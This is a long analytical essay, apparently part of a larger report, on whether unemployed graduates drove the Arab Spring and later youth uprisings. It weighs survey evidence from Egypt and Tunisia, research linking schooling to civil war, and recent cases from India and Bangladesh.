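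Educated young Egyptians were far more likely to be unemployed than those with little schooling, as the graduate account requires. But their unemployment was not rising. Between 1996 and 2006, the rate for university graduates barely moved, and the rate for people with secondary schooling fell by almost half. Mubarak had stayed in power through the higher rates of the 1990s. The fall may not mean that prospects improved, because people who stopped waiting for a government job and took informal work no longer counted as unemployed. If the position of educated Egyptians was getting worse, it was because of underemployment, which these figures do not measure.

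High unemployment among the educated may also have less to do with the job queue than Assaad suggests. If people queue for government posts, youth unemployment should be higher where the state employs more people. Across seven censuses in five Arab countries and territories, Assaad found that a province with a public employment share one standard deviation above average had youth unemployment about 2 percentage points higher. The result was only weakly significant, and he found no detectable effect for people with secondary or university education. Assaad argues that educated people look for work all over the country, so conditions in their home province matter less. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for a queue in these countries is mainly circumstantial, such as opinion polls in which most young Arabs say they would prefer a government job even at the same pay.

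### Who protested

The best evidence on the crowds comes from the Arab Barometer, a set of nationally representative opinion surveys. Beissinger, Jamal and Mazur helped to add questions about the uprisings to the 2011 round. Interviewers spoke to 1,220 adults in Egypt in June and July and 1,196 in Tunisia in September and October, and asked each whether they had protested against the president during the weeks of the uprising. In Egypt 8 percent said yes, as did 16 percent in Tunisia. The table compares these protesters with all the adults in the surveys, in percent:

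| | Egypt: all adults | Egypt: protesters | Tunisia: all adults | Tunisia: protesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary schooling or less | 38 | 16 | 46 | 20 |
| Secondary or technical | 43 | 38 | 36 | 52 |
| At least some university | 19 | 46 | 17 | 28 |
| Middle-class occupation | 25 | 55 | 19 | 30 |
| Manual worker | 10 | 9 | 14 | 17 |
| Student | 3 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Unemployed | 5 | 5 | 18 | 22 |
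| Aged 18 to 24 | 13 | 13 | 19 | 35 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 29 | 31 | 24 | 25 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 22 | 29 | 20 | 16 |

Beissinger and colleagues count employers, professionals, and government and private office staff as middle class. Egypt's uprising drew heavily on people who were educated, employed and often approaching middle age. Professionals such as lawyers, teachers and doctors made up 5 percent of adults but 17 percent of protesters. In Tunisia the protesters were younger and came from a wider range of social groups, including workers, students and the unemployed.

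Beissinger and colleagues then controlled for age and sex and separated unemployed people with at least secondary schooling from those with less. In Tunisia, the educated unemployed had about 2.5 times the odds of protesting of the comparison group, which included housewives and others outside the categories being studied. The less educated unemployed were not detectably different from that group. The graduate account predicts both results. But middle-class people with jobs had 3.2 times the comparison group's odds, so educated Tunisians were no more likely to protest if they were unemployed than if they had an office job. In Egypt, neither the educated nor the less educated unemployed differed detectably from the comparison group.

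The Egyptian results rest on only 98 protesters, about five of whom were unemployed. That sample is large enough to rule out a revolt made up largely of jobless graduates, but too small to show whether those graduates were somewhat more willing to protest than other people. People may also misreport their part in a revolution after it succeeds.

Beissinger and colleagues treat their findings as evidence against Campante and Chor, who see the same conditions in both countries. They read this as predicting that the same kinds of people would protest in each. The criticism is only partly fair, because Campante and Chor's argument covers educated people who earn less than their schooling would suggest, as well as those with no job. An Egyptian civil servant whose salary had lost much of its value fits that description, and government employees were 21 percent of Egypt's protesters, against 13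 percent of adults. The survey recorded occupations but not whether people's work matched their education, so nobody can use it to count the underemployed.

Most Egyptians with office jobs could also join the first big demonstrations without losing pay, because the one on 25 January fell on a public holiday and the much larger one on 28 January fell on a Friday, the weekly day of rest. Women made up about a fifth of Egypt's young labour force but more than a third of its young unemployed in 2006, and they were much less likely than men to join the protests in either country. A high unemployment rate among educated women therefore added fewer people to the crowds than the same rate among men would have.

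Pellicer (2020) tested whether educated young people in the region are more politically active because of their skills or their grievances, and found support for skills but little for grievances. If that is also true of the uprisings, schooling contributed by making people better able to take part, whether or not they had good jobs.

### What the protesters wanted

Many accounts of the revolution cite an April 2011 poll in Egypt by the International Republican Institute (IRI), an American organisation that promotes democracy. The *IRI Egypt Index* (2011) reports that 28 percent of respondents said they had taken part in the revolution, 25 percent by protesting and the rest by striking or acting online. Asked what had influenced them most, 64 percent named low living standards or a lack of jobs, and 19 percent named a lack of democracy and political reform.

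Campante and Chor describe the 64 percent as a share of the people who took part, and it is often cited that way. It is probably a share of nearly everyone polled, because the International Republican Institute's *Egyptian Public Opinion Survey* (2011) asked what led people "to support or participate in the protests", and 95 percent of respondents supported the revolution. The 28 percent is also too high to trust, since the Arab Barometer found 8 percent and a Gallup poll 11. Beissinger and colleagues attribute the difference to a sample that was too young and too educated. The institute's figures support the point about education, since 74 percent of its respondents had at least secondary schooling, compared with 47 percent of adults in the 2006 census.

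The Arab Barometer's answers from protesters support the same conclusion as IRI's. Interviewers asked for the two main reasons citizens had protested. Among respondents who had taken part, 67 percent in Egypt and 77 percent in Tunisia named the economy, and 56 and 60 percent named corruption. Fewer named civil and political freedom, at 29 percent in Egypt and 50 percent in Tunisia. In Egypt, 37 percent named the prospect that Mubarak's son Gamal would inherit the presidency.

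But "the economy" covers more than graduate jobs. Tunisia had cut its food subsidies, and prices rose steeply for poor households. Egypt kept its cap on the price of bread, and its ration cards covered 80 percent of the population. Beissinger and colleagues think this difference helps explain why poorer people joined the uprising in Tunisia but mostly stayed out of the one in Egypt.

Mohamed Bouazizi, the most famous protester, was not a graduate either. He sold fruit from a cart in Sidi Bouzid, in Tunisia's poor interior, and set himself on fire on 17 December 2010 after a dispute with municipal officials. News reports and social media soon described him as a university graduate with no other way to earn a living, but he had not finished secondary school. Campante and Chor argue that the rumour spread so well because it matched how many Tunisian graduates felt about their own prospects.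 They may be right, and the rumour may have brought some of those graduates onto the streets. But Bouazizi's own story is about how local officials treated a street trader, a grievance that does not depend on schooling.

### Competing explanations

Assaad's later article describes graduate hiring as part of an "authoritarian bargain", in which rulers gave politically important groups secure jobs, subsidised goods and public services, and expected political quiet in return. Shantayanan Devarajan and Elena Ianchovichina, economists at the World Bank, argue that the uprisings happened because governments could no longer keep their side of this social contract. Their explanation overlaps with the graduate account but covers many more people, since a teacher with a shrinking salary and a child in a bad school has lost as much from the bargain's failure as a graduate without a post.

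The accounts disagree about who lost most as governments retreated from the bargain. Assaad argues that governments protected people who already had public jobs, so young people entering the job market were hurt most. Beissinger and colleagues argue that in Egypt the established salaried class lost most, as public pay and services deteriorated and the government sold off state industries. The protesters' ages support Beissinger and colleagues on Egypt and Assaad on Tunisia. Neither account explains well why the uprisings happened when they did, because both governments had been retreating from the bargain since the 1980s.

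Average incomes do not help explain the timing of the Arab Spring. Economic Research Forum's *Why economists missed the Arab Spring* reports that the region's economies grew by 4 to 5 percent a year in the decade before the uprisings, or 2 to 2.5 percent per person. Poverty was falling in Tunisia, and inequality was falling in Egypt. Yet in Gallup's polls, the share of Egyptians who rated their lives highly enough to count as "thriving" more than halved between 2005 and 2010. Some researchers therefore look to falling satisfaction rather than falling income, but this explanation fits poorly across countries. *Class Grievances* (Olmsted and Yousif, 2023) reviews polling on how people saw their present and future circumstances. Ratings collapsed in Egypt and Tunisia between 2007 and 2010, but they fell about as far in Morocco, which had no revolution, and did not change in Yemen, which had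 an uprising.

Crony capitalism, in which firms prosper through connections to the ruler, fits the anger about corruption. Olmsted and Yousif used World Bank surveys of businesses from the years before 2011 and found that complaints about corruption were especially common in Egypt, Syria and Yemen, all of which had uprisings. The surveys did not cover Tunisia. Cronyism may also help explain the shortage of graduate jobs, since protected firms have less need to expand and can keep out competitors that would have hired people. If so, the two explanations are compatible. Olmsted and Yousif find "no smoking gun" for any single economic cause.

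According to the youth-bulge account, the uprisings happened because the young generation was so large. Between 1980 and 2010, the share of people aged 15 to 24 in the population aged 15 and over rose in Egypt, Syria and Yemen, but it fell in Tunisia, where the uprisings began, and in Morocco, Jordan and Algeria. The protesters' ages fit the account even worse. Young people were overrepresented among protesters in Tunisia, where their share of the population had fallen, but in Egypt 18-to-24-year-olds were no more common among protesters than among adults generally.

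Campante and Chor prefer to look at people aged 25 to 39, whose share grew in every country that had a major uprising. Arab Barometer data give little support for focusing on this group, since people aged 25 to 34 made up almost the same share of protesters as of adults in both countries.

### Rulers who stayed in power

Several Arab countries with similar gains in schooling kept their rulers. Between 1980 and 2010, average schooling rose by 5.2 years in the United Arab Emirates, more than in Egypt, and by 4.1 years in Saudi Arabia, about the same as in Tunisia. These states could still afford the bargain. According to Assaad, the public sector employed 72 percent of working Saudi citizens, 87 percent of Qataris and over 90 percent of Emiratis. The schooling was often poor. In a 2007 international mathematics test, 84 percent of Qatari eighth-graders scored below the lowest benchmark. Young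 people with credentials but weak skills still got secure posts, and there was little unrest.

That supports the graduate account, but oil money also pays for security forces and spares citizens most taxes, so jobs may not explain why the Gulf stayed quiet. Bahrain is an awkward case because average schooling there rose by 4.7 years and income per person was more than ten times Yemen's, yet it had one of the largest uprisings for its size. Bahrain's royal family is Sunni and most of its citizens are Shia, and the protesters' main demands were political.

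Jordan and Morocco are closer comparisons because neither has much oil. Judging by unemployment among young graduates, both should have been at greater risk than Egypt. People did protest in both countries in 2011, but the kings made concessions and kept their thrones. (Morocco had large youth protests again in 2025.) Unemployment among the educated is not enough by itself to bring down a ruler.

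The wages employers paid for education may matter more. Campante and Chor cite a comparison of immigrants in the United States with similar people who had stayed at home. Egyptians with some university education earned over 13 times as much in America as at home, and those with secondary schooling or less earned about ten times as much. In Jordan the multiples were 4.2 for some university education and 4.8 for some secondary education, and in Morocco both were about two. Egypt therefore underpaid its most educated workers to an unusual degree, and Yemen did so by a smaller margin. Graduates in Jordan also had more options when government hiring slowed, because formal private firms took on many of them, often on temporary contracts. These differences favour a version of the graduate account based on underpayment, though the wage data cover only four Arab countries and leave out Tunisia. Beissinger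 and colleagues cite research with a simpler explanation, which attributes the different outcomes to oil and hereditary monarchy.

### Egypt and Tunisia since 2011

The revolutions did not solve graduate unemployment. Tunisian official figures put unemployment among graduates of all ages at about 23 percent in 2010, about a third in 2012 and around a quarter in 2025. For several years Tunisians changed their governments through elections under a new constitution, but graduate unemployment was higher than in Ben Ali's last year. In July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament, to cheers from crowds who blamed the parties for the state of the economy. He won a second term in October 2024 after the authorities jailed or barred most serious rivals.

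Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood in 2012. The army removed him a year later after enormous protests. General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi became president in 2014 and won a third term in December 2023. Five years after the revolution, Brookings' *Educated but unemployed* still described joblessness among educated young Egyptians as a major challenge. A later column from the Economic Research Forum put unemployment among young university graduates at 34 percent, about the same as in 2006.

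Egypt's overall unemployment rate fell from about 13 percent in 2013 to below 7 percent by 2025. Yet according to the OECD, employment grew by 1.5 percent a year over the ten years to 2021, while the population grew by 2.4 percent. The unemployment rate can only fall then if many people stop looking for work. Open Access Government's *Demographic pressures on the Egyptian labour market* (2023) warns of another surge of young job seekers. It cites an estimate by Assaad that the economy must grow by more than 7 percent a year just to keep unemployment stable.

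Egypt has not had another uprising on the scale of 2011 or 2013. According to *Youth political engagement during the Arab Spring* (2025), young people's political engagement rose sharply in both countries in 2011 and 2012, then fell back to its earlier low level. Unemployment among educated young Egyptians was high in 1996, 2006 and again after the revolution, so it cannot explain why people rose up in 2011 in particular. Repression is the most likely reason for the quiet since 2013, as it was for the quiet in China.

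### How much the graduate account explains

In Tunisia, unemployed people with at least secondary schooling made up at most 16 percent of protesters, and those with higher education made up 7 percent. If everyone in the wider group, those with at least secondary schooling, had been only as likely to protest as the comparison group of the same age and sex, the crowds would have been roughly a tenth smaller. In Egypt, unemployed people of all education levels made up 5 percent of protesters, so the crowds would have been almost as large without them. The claim that unemployed graduates made these revolutions is wrong for Egypt, and in Tunisia they account for a modest part of the protest.

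Unemployed graduates may have mattered more at the start in Tunisia. *Process of Revolutionary Protest* combines survey data, interviews and a catalogue of events, and finds that the kinds of people who took part changed significantly as the uprising went on. A small group can matter a great deal in the first week, when a protest might still die out. But Beissinger and colleagues credit union activists and prominent lawyers, most of whom had jobs, with helping to spread the protests from Sidi Bouzid to the capital.

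A looser version of the account holds up better. In this version, schooling produced many people able to organise and protest, and the state then failed to give them the lives it had led them to expect. Nearly half of Egypt's protesters had been to university, compared with a fifth of adults, and most named the economy as a reason for the protests. This version is hard to tell apart from the broken social contract explanation, and in it the government's promises are as much to blame as the number of graduates. Surveys of protesters cannot explain why the presidents fell, because that depended on the army in both countries. Tunisia's generals would not defend Ben Ali against the crowds, and Egypt's generals pushed Mubarak out.

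## The evidence that education makes countries more peaceful

The Arab uprisings began as mass protests, and in Libya, Syria and Yemen they turned into civil wars. Over decades of research, most studies have found that countries with more schooling have fewer civil wars, and aid organisations use that finding to argue for education budgets. Finnel, Irving and colleagues (2024), in a brief for the Global Partnership for Education, which supports school systems in nearly 90 lower-income countries, start from the evidence that education and peace go together. If this link holds for graduates too, AI tutors could make poor countries safer even where jobs are scarce.

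### Why schooling might prevent war

The economist Paul Collier argued in 2000 that educated young men are harder for rebel groups to recruit because they have better-paid work to lose. Campante and Chor use the same opportunity-cost reasoning to explain why underpaid graduates protest. Their conclusions differ because a demonstration takes a day and a rebellion takes years.

In the earlier invented example, the early school leaver earned 1 dollar an hour and the graduate earned 2 dollars in a weak labour market. A year with a rebel group takes up about 2,000 hours of working time, so the early leaver gives up 2,000 dollars and the graduate gives up 4,000. Schooling also adds less to a rifleman's usefulness than to a protest organiser's. A weak labour market can therefore lead graduates to protest without leading them to join a rebel army.

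This deterrent works only if education raises earnings. If employers offer graduates no more than early leavers, both give up the same 2,000 dollars, and a graduate with no job gives up only the career they still hope for. Rohner and Saia (2020), in *Education and Conflict*, provide the best evidence that schools reduce violence, but in a summary of their research they also warn that high levels of education combined with a poorly functioning labour market could fuel tensions.

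The political scientist Clayton Thyne argues in *ABC's, 123's, and the Golden Rule* (2006) that education also reduces conflict in ways that do not depend on wages. A government that builds and staffs schools shows people that it cares about their lives, which gives them less reason to rebel. Southern Sudan had roughly 45 percent of the country's population but less than 14 percent of its primary schools, a major grievance in a 22-year civil war. Former fighters in Sierra Leone repeatedly told interviewers that they had joined armed groups partly because they wanted an education.

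Thyne also argues that schools teach people to pursue their demands peacefully, because children learn to work with others from different backgrounds and find out how laws and governments operate. Schooling may also protect a state less directly. A better-educated workforce pays more tax, which can fund an army, and rebels cannot loot people's knowledge as they can loot a diamond mine.

### Comparisons between countries

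Thyne tested these ideas using data on 160 countries from 1980 to 1999, a period in which 49 civil wars began. A conflict counted as a civil war if it killed at least 1,000 people, averaged at least 100 deaths a year and killed at least 100 people on each side. Thyne added measures of education to an existing statistical model that predicted civil war from income, population, terrain, recent independence and other factors.

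An increase in primary enrolment from one standard deviation below the average to one above it was associated with a 73 percent lower risk of civil war. Equivalent increases were associated with a 68 percent lower risk for male secondary enrolment, 54 percent for government spending on education and 43 percent for adult literacy. A 73 percent reduction would take a country from a 3 percent chance of war each year to less than 1 percent. Enrolment in higher education made no detectable difference.

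The model allowed for income, which matters because rich countries have good schools and few civil wars. Most of the results also held when Thyne looked only at countries with below-average income, where 47 of the 49 wars began. Thyne found no statistical sign that approaching wars were causing enrolment to fall. Some of the estimates are shaky, because those for spending and literacy were significant only at the 10 percent level and Thyne used software to fill many gaps in the education data. A harder problem is that a government that neglects its schools for decades may also be corrupt or brutal, and the neglect of schools may not be what provokes the rebellion.

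The broadest summary of this research is *Does Education Lead to Pacification?* (Østby, Urdal and Dupuy, 2018), which reviewed 42 quantitative studies published between 1996 and 2016. The studies tested whether political violence was related to how much education people had, how fast education was expanding, how unequally groups shared it, or what schools taught. The review describes an emerging consensus that education generally reduces political violence.

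The American Educational Research Association, which published the review, presents the conclusion more strongly in a news release, *Does More Education Stem Political Violence?* (2018). In it, Østby states that raising primary, secondary or postsecondary education "reduces most forms of armed conflict", and the researchers see little reason for governments to be cautious about expanding access quickly. A lack of education among men was the strongest predictor of conflict. *Education and Conflict* (Østby and Urdal, 2011), an earlier review of 30 studies by two of the researchers, reached a similar conclusion and lists among its findings that rapid expansion of higher education "is not a threat".

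This is the most direct answer in the literature to Huntington, who thought that fast-growing enrolment was dangerous. But it concerns political violence, and a country could double its universities without starting a war and still see crowds of graduates drive out its president. None of the 42 studies used a randomized trial or an instrumental variable, a method that isolates changes in schooling that have an outside cause, and studies of the same countries over the same decades can share the same errors.

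### Indonesia's school-building programme

Rohner and Saia studied an Indonesian school-building programme that came close to an experiment. Between 1973 and 1979 the government used oil revenue to build more than 61,000 primary schools, more than doubling the country's total. Enrolment among children aged 7 to 12 rose from 69 percent in 1973 to 83 percent in 1978. The government aimed to build more schools where more children were out of school, so some districts gained many more than others.

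Rohner and Saia compared how conflict changed in these districts. Suppose two districts each had violence in 6 percent of years before the programme, and then one gained one school per 1,000 children and the other gained three. If violence later occurred in 10 percent of years in the first district and 7 percent in the second, the two extra schools per 1,000 children would appear to have reduced the share of years with violence by 3 percentage points. The comparison works even though violence rose in both districts, provided they would otherwise have followed similar paths. Rohner and Saia found that violence had followed similar trends in high-building and low-building districts before 1974. They also allowed for a separate long-run trend in each district and separate shocks in each province every year.

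No existing dataset went back far enough, so they built one from the *Sydney Morning Herald*. Software searched more than 820,000 articles for those that mentioned Indonesia, then looked for sentences with words such as "battle", "riot" and "massacre" and matched the places named to 289 districts. The resulting dataset recorded violence in about 8 percent of district-years between 1955 and 1994. An Australian newspaper must have missed many small clashes, and a word search can mistake other events for violence. But a second newspaper gave similar results, as did three other databases for the years they covered.

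One more school per 1,000 children reduced the annual chance of violence in a district by about 1.7 percentage points after 1978, nearly a quarter of the average. The effect grew as more former pupils reached fighting age, and it was 4.9 points in 1990–94. In a summary for a general audience, Rohner and Saia report that 1.25 more schools per 1,000 children had cut the risk by three-quarters by the end of the period. But they compare the reduction with the average risk over all forty years, and violence surged in the early 1990s, so the reduction was probably a smaller share of the risk at the time.

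The effect is surprisingly large given how little schooling each child gained on average. The economist Esther Duflo had earlier found that one more school per 1,000 children raised average schooling by only 0.12 to 0.19 years, or about two months. Rohner and Saia suggest that the children who would otherwise have stayed out of school may have been the most likely to fight, and that their schooling may also have influenced siblings and friends. Both explanations are plausible, but Rohner and Saia did not measure either.

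They did test several explanations:

- **Religious tolerance.** Schools reduced violence more in religiously divided districts. In a 2014 survey, people who had been young enough to attend the new schools were slightly more willing to trust people of other religions and to accept a relative marrying one. They were about as religious as other people. Tolerance between ethnic groups did not change, perhaps because the national curriculum stressed religious tolerance in particular.
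- **Earnings.** Schools also reduced violence more where primary education brought larger economic gains, which Rohner and Saia judged partly by whether educated people were more likely to live in brick houses. This difference emerged only after some years and was smaller than the difference between more and less religiously divided districts.
- **Gratitude for public services.** A water and sanitation programme in the same period had no detectable effect on violence. This is awkward for Thyne's argument that public investment calms people by showing that the state cares, although Thyne had found that countries with higher child vaccination rates also had fewer civil wars.

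The tolerance result suggests that the benefit came partly from what the schools taught. But the changes in attitudes were small. One more school per 1,000 children raised the trust score by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3, which seems too little to explain such a large fall in violence.

### When schooling does not pay

Rohner and Saia's estimates imply that schools reduced violence in 240 of the 262 districts for which they had the necessary data. In the other 22, education brought so little economic benefit that the predicted effect disappeared. The model would have predicted less violence in all 22 if their returns to schooling had been average. This gives some support to Campante and Chor's view that schooling has different political effects where it leads to good jobs, though the 22 results are predictions from a model, not separate measurements.

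The economists Therese Azeng and Thierry Yogo looked more directly at unemployment. In *Youth Unemployment and Political Instability in Selected Developing Countries* (2013), an African Development Bank working paper, they found that youth unemployment was associated with more political instability in 24 countries between 1980 and 2010. In *Youth Unemployment, Education and Political Instability* (2015), they examined whether schooling changed this relationship in 40 countries between 1991 and 2009, measuring the scale of political violence and the number of coups.

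Azeng and Yogo tested whether schooling changes the link between youth unemployment and violence, and the answer depended on the statistical model. In the simplest model, schooling made no detectable difference. In two others, the link was weaker where people had more schooling, which is the result they emphasise. But when they also allowed for inequality and democracy, the link was stronger where people had more schooling. They conclude that the relationship between youth unemployment and instability is not robust, and that unemployment may be a symptom of problems that also cause unrest.

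Azeng and Yogo's study is weak evidence both for and against the idea that jobless graduates cause violence. They measured the share of unemployed people who were young, which is high in any country with a young population, even if most of its young people have jobs. The data include only one observation each for Liberia and Sierra Leone, which both had civil wars in the 1990s. The schooling figures are national averages, so they do not show whether the unemployed were educated.

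### Exceptions to the pacifying effect

Østby and colleagues found that countries where religious or ethnic groups have very unequal access to education tend to have more conflict. In a review for the British Council, Gallagher, Robinson and colleagues (2018) describe how schools can inflame ethnic divisions through unequal funding or by disparaging minorities. So expanding a country's schooling could make conflict more likely if most of the new schooling goes to a group that is already better educated. AI tutors could have this effect if they worked well only in the majority's language.

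Schooling can also increase violence among the people who receive it. Ives and Breslawski (2022), in *Greed, grievance, or graduates?*, studied ethnic groups in Africa and Central America, some of which had no share in political power. Violence was most likely in areas where members of the excluded groups were highly educated. Ives and Breslawski argue that education gives people both the desire and the means to address grievances, and that people who cannot do so through elections or peaceful protest are more likely to support rebels. In Sri Lanka, for example, the government changed university admissions in the 1970s in ways that cut the share of Tamils studying medicine and engineering, and some of the first Tamil militant groups grew out of student politics.

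Thyne's argument that schools teach people to press claims peacefully depends on the government responding to those claims. Campante and Chor similarly suggested that elections let educated, frustrated people remove a government without an uprising.

Terrorists are another exception, since many are better educated than the people around them. Studies of Hezbollah, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad found that their militants had at least as much schooling as the average person. In the AERA release, Urdal attributes this to terrorist groups choosing the most capable volunteers. If 200 of 1,000 volunteers are graduates and a group picks 50, it could pick only graduates even if graduates were no keener to join than anyone else. On this account, more schooling would not produce more volunteers, though it might give the groups more competent ones.

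There is little evidence on how what schools teach affects conflict. Østby and Urdal warned in an earlier review that the content and quality of education might spur conflict, but Østby said in 2018 that the researchers had been surprised to find no evidence on how either affects the risk of violence. Some schools do teach hatred, but Thyne argues that extremist schools often fill a gap left by the state. At the time, Pakistan spent less than 2 percent of its national income on government schools, and religious schools took in many of the children whom the state failed.

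### Civil war and protest

Campante and Chor studied demonstrations and changes of leader, while most of the studies that Østby and colleagues reviewed were about armed violence. Both sets of findings can be right if schooling affects protest and armed violence differently.

Thyne tested this directly by using the same measures of education to predict protest and low-level rebellion between 1985 and 1999, and comparing the results with those for civil war between 1980 and 1999. Protest ranged from verbal opposition to large demonstrations, and low-level rebellion from political banditry to small guerrilla attacks.

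| Higher level of | Protest | Low-level rebellion | Civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary enrolment | No clear link | No clear link | Less |
| Secondary enrolment | No clear link | No clear link | Less |
| Male secondary enrolment | No clear link | Less | Less |
| Education spending | No clear link | Less | Less |
| Adult literacy | More | Less | Less |
| Higher education enrolment | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |

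Countries where more adults could read had more protest but less rebellion and less war. No other measure of education had a detectable link with protest. Higher education had no detectable link with any outcome, although the theory gives the most reason to expect one there. Thyne suggests that university enrolment rises so closely with national income that the model could not separate their effects.

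The two forms of unrest can involve different people, as they did in Sierra Leone. University students protested against one-party rule in the 1980s. After the government cracked down, the students drew back. Unemployed young people from Freetown, who had little education, took their place, and the movement became more violent. The country was at war by 1991.

Rohner and Saia describe a move from "violence" to "voice", but they found evidence only of less violence. When they searched the same newspaper for peaceful protests, they found that school building had no detectable effect on them. That result is uncertain, because the newspaper reported peaceful protests in only about 2 percent of district-years. In the most demanding version of the analysis, the estimate is consistent with peaceful protests rising by up to about half for each extra school per 1,000 children. The data also come from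 a dictatorship that left little room for protest. The fall in violence did not keep President Suharto, whose government built the schools, in power. Students led mass protests during a financial crisis, and he resigned in May 1998, four years after the data end.

War and protest are hard to separate. The Indonesian measure of violence includes riots, so schools may have reduced some forms of urban unrest as well as armed rebellion. Protests can also lead to war, as they did in Syria when the government fired on the crowds. If schooling makes protest more likely, it can make war more likely where the state responds with force, even if few of the protesters become fighters.

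### From primary school to university

The strongest causal evidence that education promotes peace concerns primary schools. Rohner and Saia themselves caution that secondary or tertiary schooling may have different effects. Indonesia's new pupils learned to read in a country where fewer than half of adults had finished primary school, and grew up during two decades of fast economic growth. A graduate entering an overcrowded job market today is in a very different position.

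The evidence on universities is mixed. Østby told AERA that more postsecondary education reduces armed conflict, while Thyne found no such effect after allowing for income. Thyne found that higher university enrolment went with more civil war in the second-richest fifth of countries, but only four wars began in that group, so this may well be chance. Rohner and Saia cite research by Francesco Passarelli and Guido Tabellini, who found that people with primary education were less likely to take part in lawful demonstrations and people with tertiary education were more likely to.

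Few studies since 2018 distinguish both between levels of schooling and between violent and peaceful unrest. *Polarized education levels and civil unrest* (Canavire-Bacarreza, Cotton and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to separating levels of schooling. It reports more political instability, domestic terrorism, civil conflict and civil war in countries where large shares of people had either no schooling or a university education. Expanding universities while many children still miss school could therefore be riskier than raising everyone's education together. However, all four measures rose together, so the study provides no evidence that graduates affect protest and war differently.

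A primary schooling programme that reduces the risk of civil war in one generation can increase the number of people competing for graduate jobs in the next. Akresh, Halim and Kleemans, whose research Rohner and Saia cite, found that children whose parents had benefited from the Indonesian programme were 20 to 25 percent more likely to complete university.

Unlike these expansions, AI tutoring would mostly help pupils who are already in school learn more. Thyne's estimates suggest that the benefit of higher enrolment is largest where few children attend and almost disappears as enrolment approaches 100 percent. Pupils who learn from a phone may also miss some of what the Indonesian schools provided, such as classmates from other religions. Researchers have studied how peace relates to enrolment, spending and years of schooling, but they know much less about whether peace depends on how much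 pupils learn.

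## The argument that bad government, not schooling, causes uprisings

People who blame uprisings on bad government argue that graduate unemployment cannot explain them, because it is high in many countries almost every year and uprisings are rare. They point instead to corruption, officials who keep good jobs for friends and relatives, police violence, and the particular incident that sets off the protests. If they are right, AI tutors add little danger, because a competent government could survive a surplus of graduates and a corrupt one would be at risk whatever its schools did.

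Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, apply the argument to the youth protests of 2024 and 2025. They accept that weak economies and high youth unemployment lie behind many of these protests, but conclude that the protesters' "true rallying cry seems to be corruption".

The strongest statistic for this argument comes from India, where about 35 percent of young graduates were unemployed in 1983 and about 40 percent in 2023. *The Failed Promise of Higher Education* (Priya and Abraham, 2026) takes these figures from *State of Working India 2026*, a report by Azim Premji University, where Priya and Abraham work. The Wire's summary of the report, *Nearly 40% of Indian Graduates Under the Age of 25 Are Unemployed*, adds that the rate stayed in this range throughout. India's governments changed many times over that period, but through elections and collapsing coalitions, never through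 an uprising. Then, in July 2026, nationwide protests forced out the education minister. Because the unemployment rate had hardly changed, it cannot explain why this happened in 2026 and not in 1996.

### The Indian figures in detail

Other Indian figures did move, and people who think graduate joblessness matters point to these:

| | 1983 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 5 million | 63 million |
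| Unemployment among graduates under 25 | 35% | 40% |
| Unemployment among graduates aged 25 to 29 | 12% | 20% |

According to The Wire's summary, the 63 million are graduates in their twenties, and 11 million of them were unemployed. Even if 35 percent of all 5 million graduates had been unemployed in 1983, that would have been only 1.75 million people. The number of unemployed graduates therefore rose at least sixfold while India's population roughly doubled. Protest organisers need people, so this number may matter more than the unemployment rate.

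The steady rate also applies only to graduates under 25, who have had little time to find work. Among graduates in their late twenties, about one in eight was still looking for work in 1983 and one in five in 2023. The university's researchers followed young male graduates for a year after they first reported being unemployed. About half found some kind of work, but only 7 percent found a permanent salaried job. In a podcast interview, *India's Youth Boom Meets a Jobs Bust* (2026), Abraham described an economy with "no job ladder", in which people who start in informal work seldom move up to secure jobs.

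Between 2004 and 2011, during the information technology boom, the real earnings of graduate men in their twenties grew by 4 percent a year. Since 2017 graduate men's earnings have fallen by about 0.1 percent a year, and a young male graduate now earns slightly less than one did in 2011. Priya and Abraham attribute more than 90 percent of the fall to lower pay within each industry and type of job, and only about 10 percent to a shift into worse kinds of work. Families who paid for degrees during the boom had good reason to expect higher pay. In a 2026 survey that Priya and Abraham cite, 73 percent of undergraduates expected a starting salary above 500,000 rupees a year, but only 40 percent of new recruits got one.

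This is a good reply to the claim that nothing had changed, but it has weaknesses. Graduates still earn about twice as much as non-graduates when they start work, so a degree is still worth having. The number of graduates and their pay also changed gradually, which would explain a growing risk of unrest better than the outbreak of an uprising in a particular month.

India has had repeated protests over how the state hands out jobs, along with high graduate unemployment, but none of these protests overthrew a government. In 1990 the government reserved 27 percent of central government jobs for a group of disadvantaged castes, and students across the north protested, some by setting themselves on fire. In January 2022 job seekers in Bihar burned railway carriages in a dispute over a recruitment exam, after more than 10 million people had applied for about 35,000 posts.

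### Bangladesh: quotas for government jobs

The Bangladeshi uprising of 2024 also began as a dispute over how government jobs were allocated. Officials had long reserved 56 percent of civil service posts for particular groups, including 30 percent for descendants of people who fought in the 1971 war of independence. After student protests in 2018, Sheikh Hasina's government abolished the quotas for the better posts, but the High Court restored them in June 2024. About 400,000 graduates were competing each year for some 3,000 posts. If officials filled every quota, about 1,320 posts would be left for open competition, or one for every 300 candidates.

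Students began blocking roads in early July. Police and the ruling party's student wing attacked them, and more than a hundred people had died by 21 July, when the Supreme Court cut the quotas to 7 percent. The ruling met most of the original demand, but the protests grew because people began to demand justice for the dead, and then Hasina's resignation. Hasina fled to India on 5 August. The UN's human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died.

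The graduate account explains the start of this uprising well, since the first protesters were educated people competing for scarce, secure jobs, but it explains the end poorly. Hasina fell two weeks after the students had largely won on quotas, and the killings are the obvious reason. Even at the start, the students were asking for fair access to government jobs, not for more of them. The court's ruling improved a candidate's chances from about 1 in 300 to about 1 in 140, so more than 99 percent would still fail. But fairness matters more to people when many compete for few jobs, so a surplus of graduates can make favouritism more likely to provoke unrest.

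The Bangladesh Nationalist Party won the February 2026 election, and its leader, Tarique Rahman, became prime minister. The party that student leaders had founded won only a handful of seats. One of the quotas that ended had been for women, who have since lost ground in government recruitment, according to Geo News' *Bangladesh women lose ground after quota reform* (2026).

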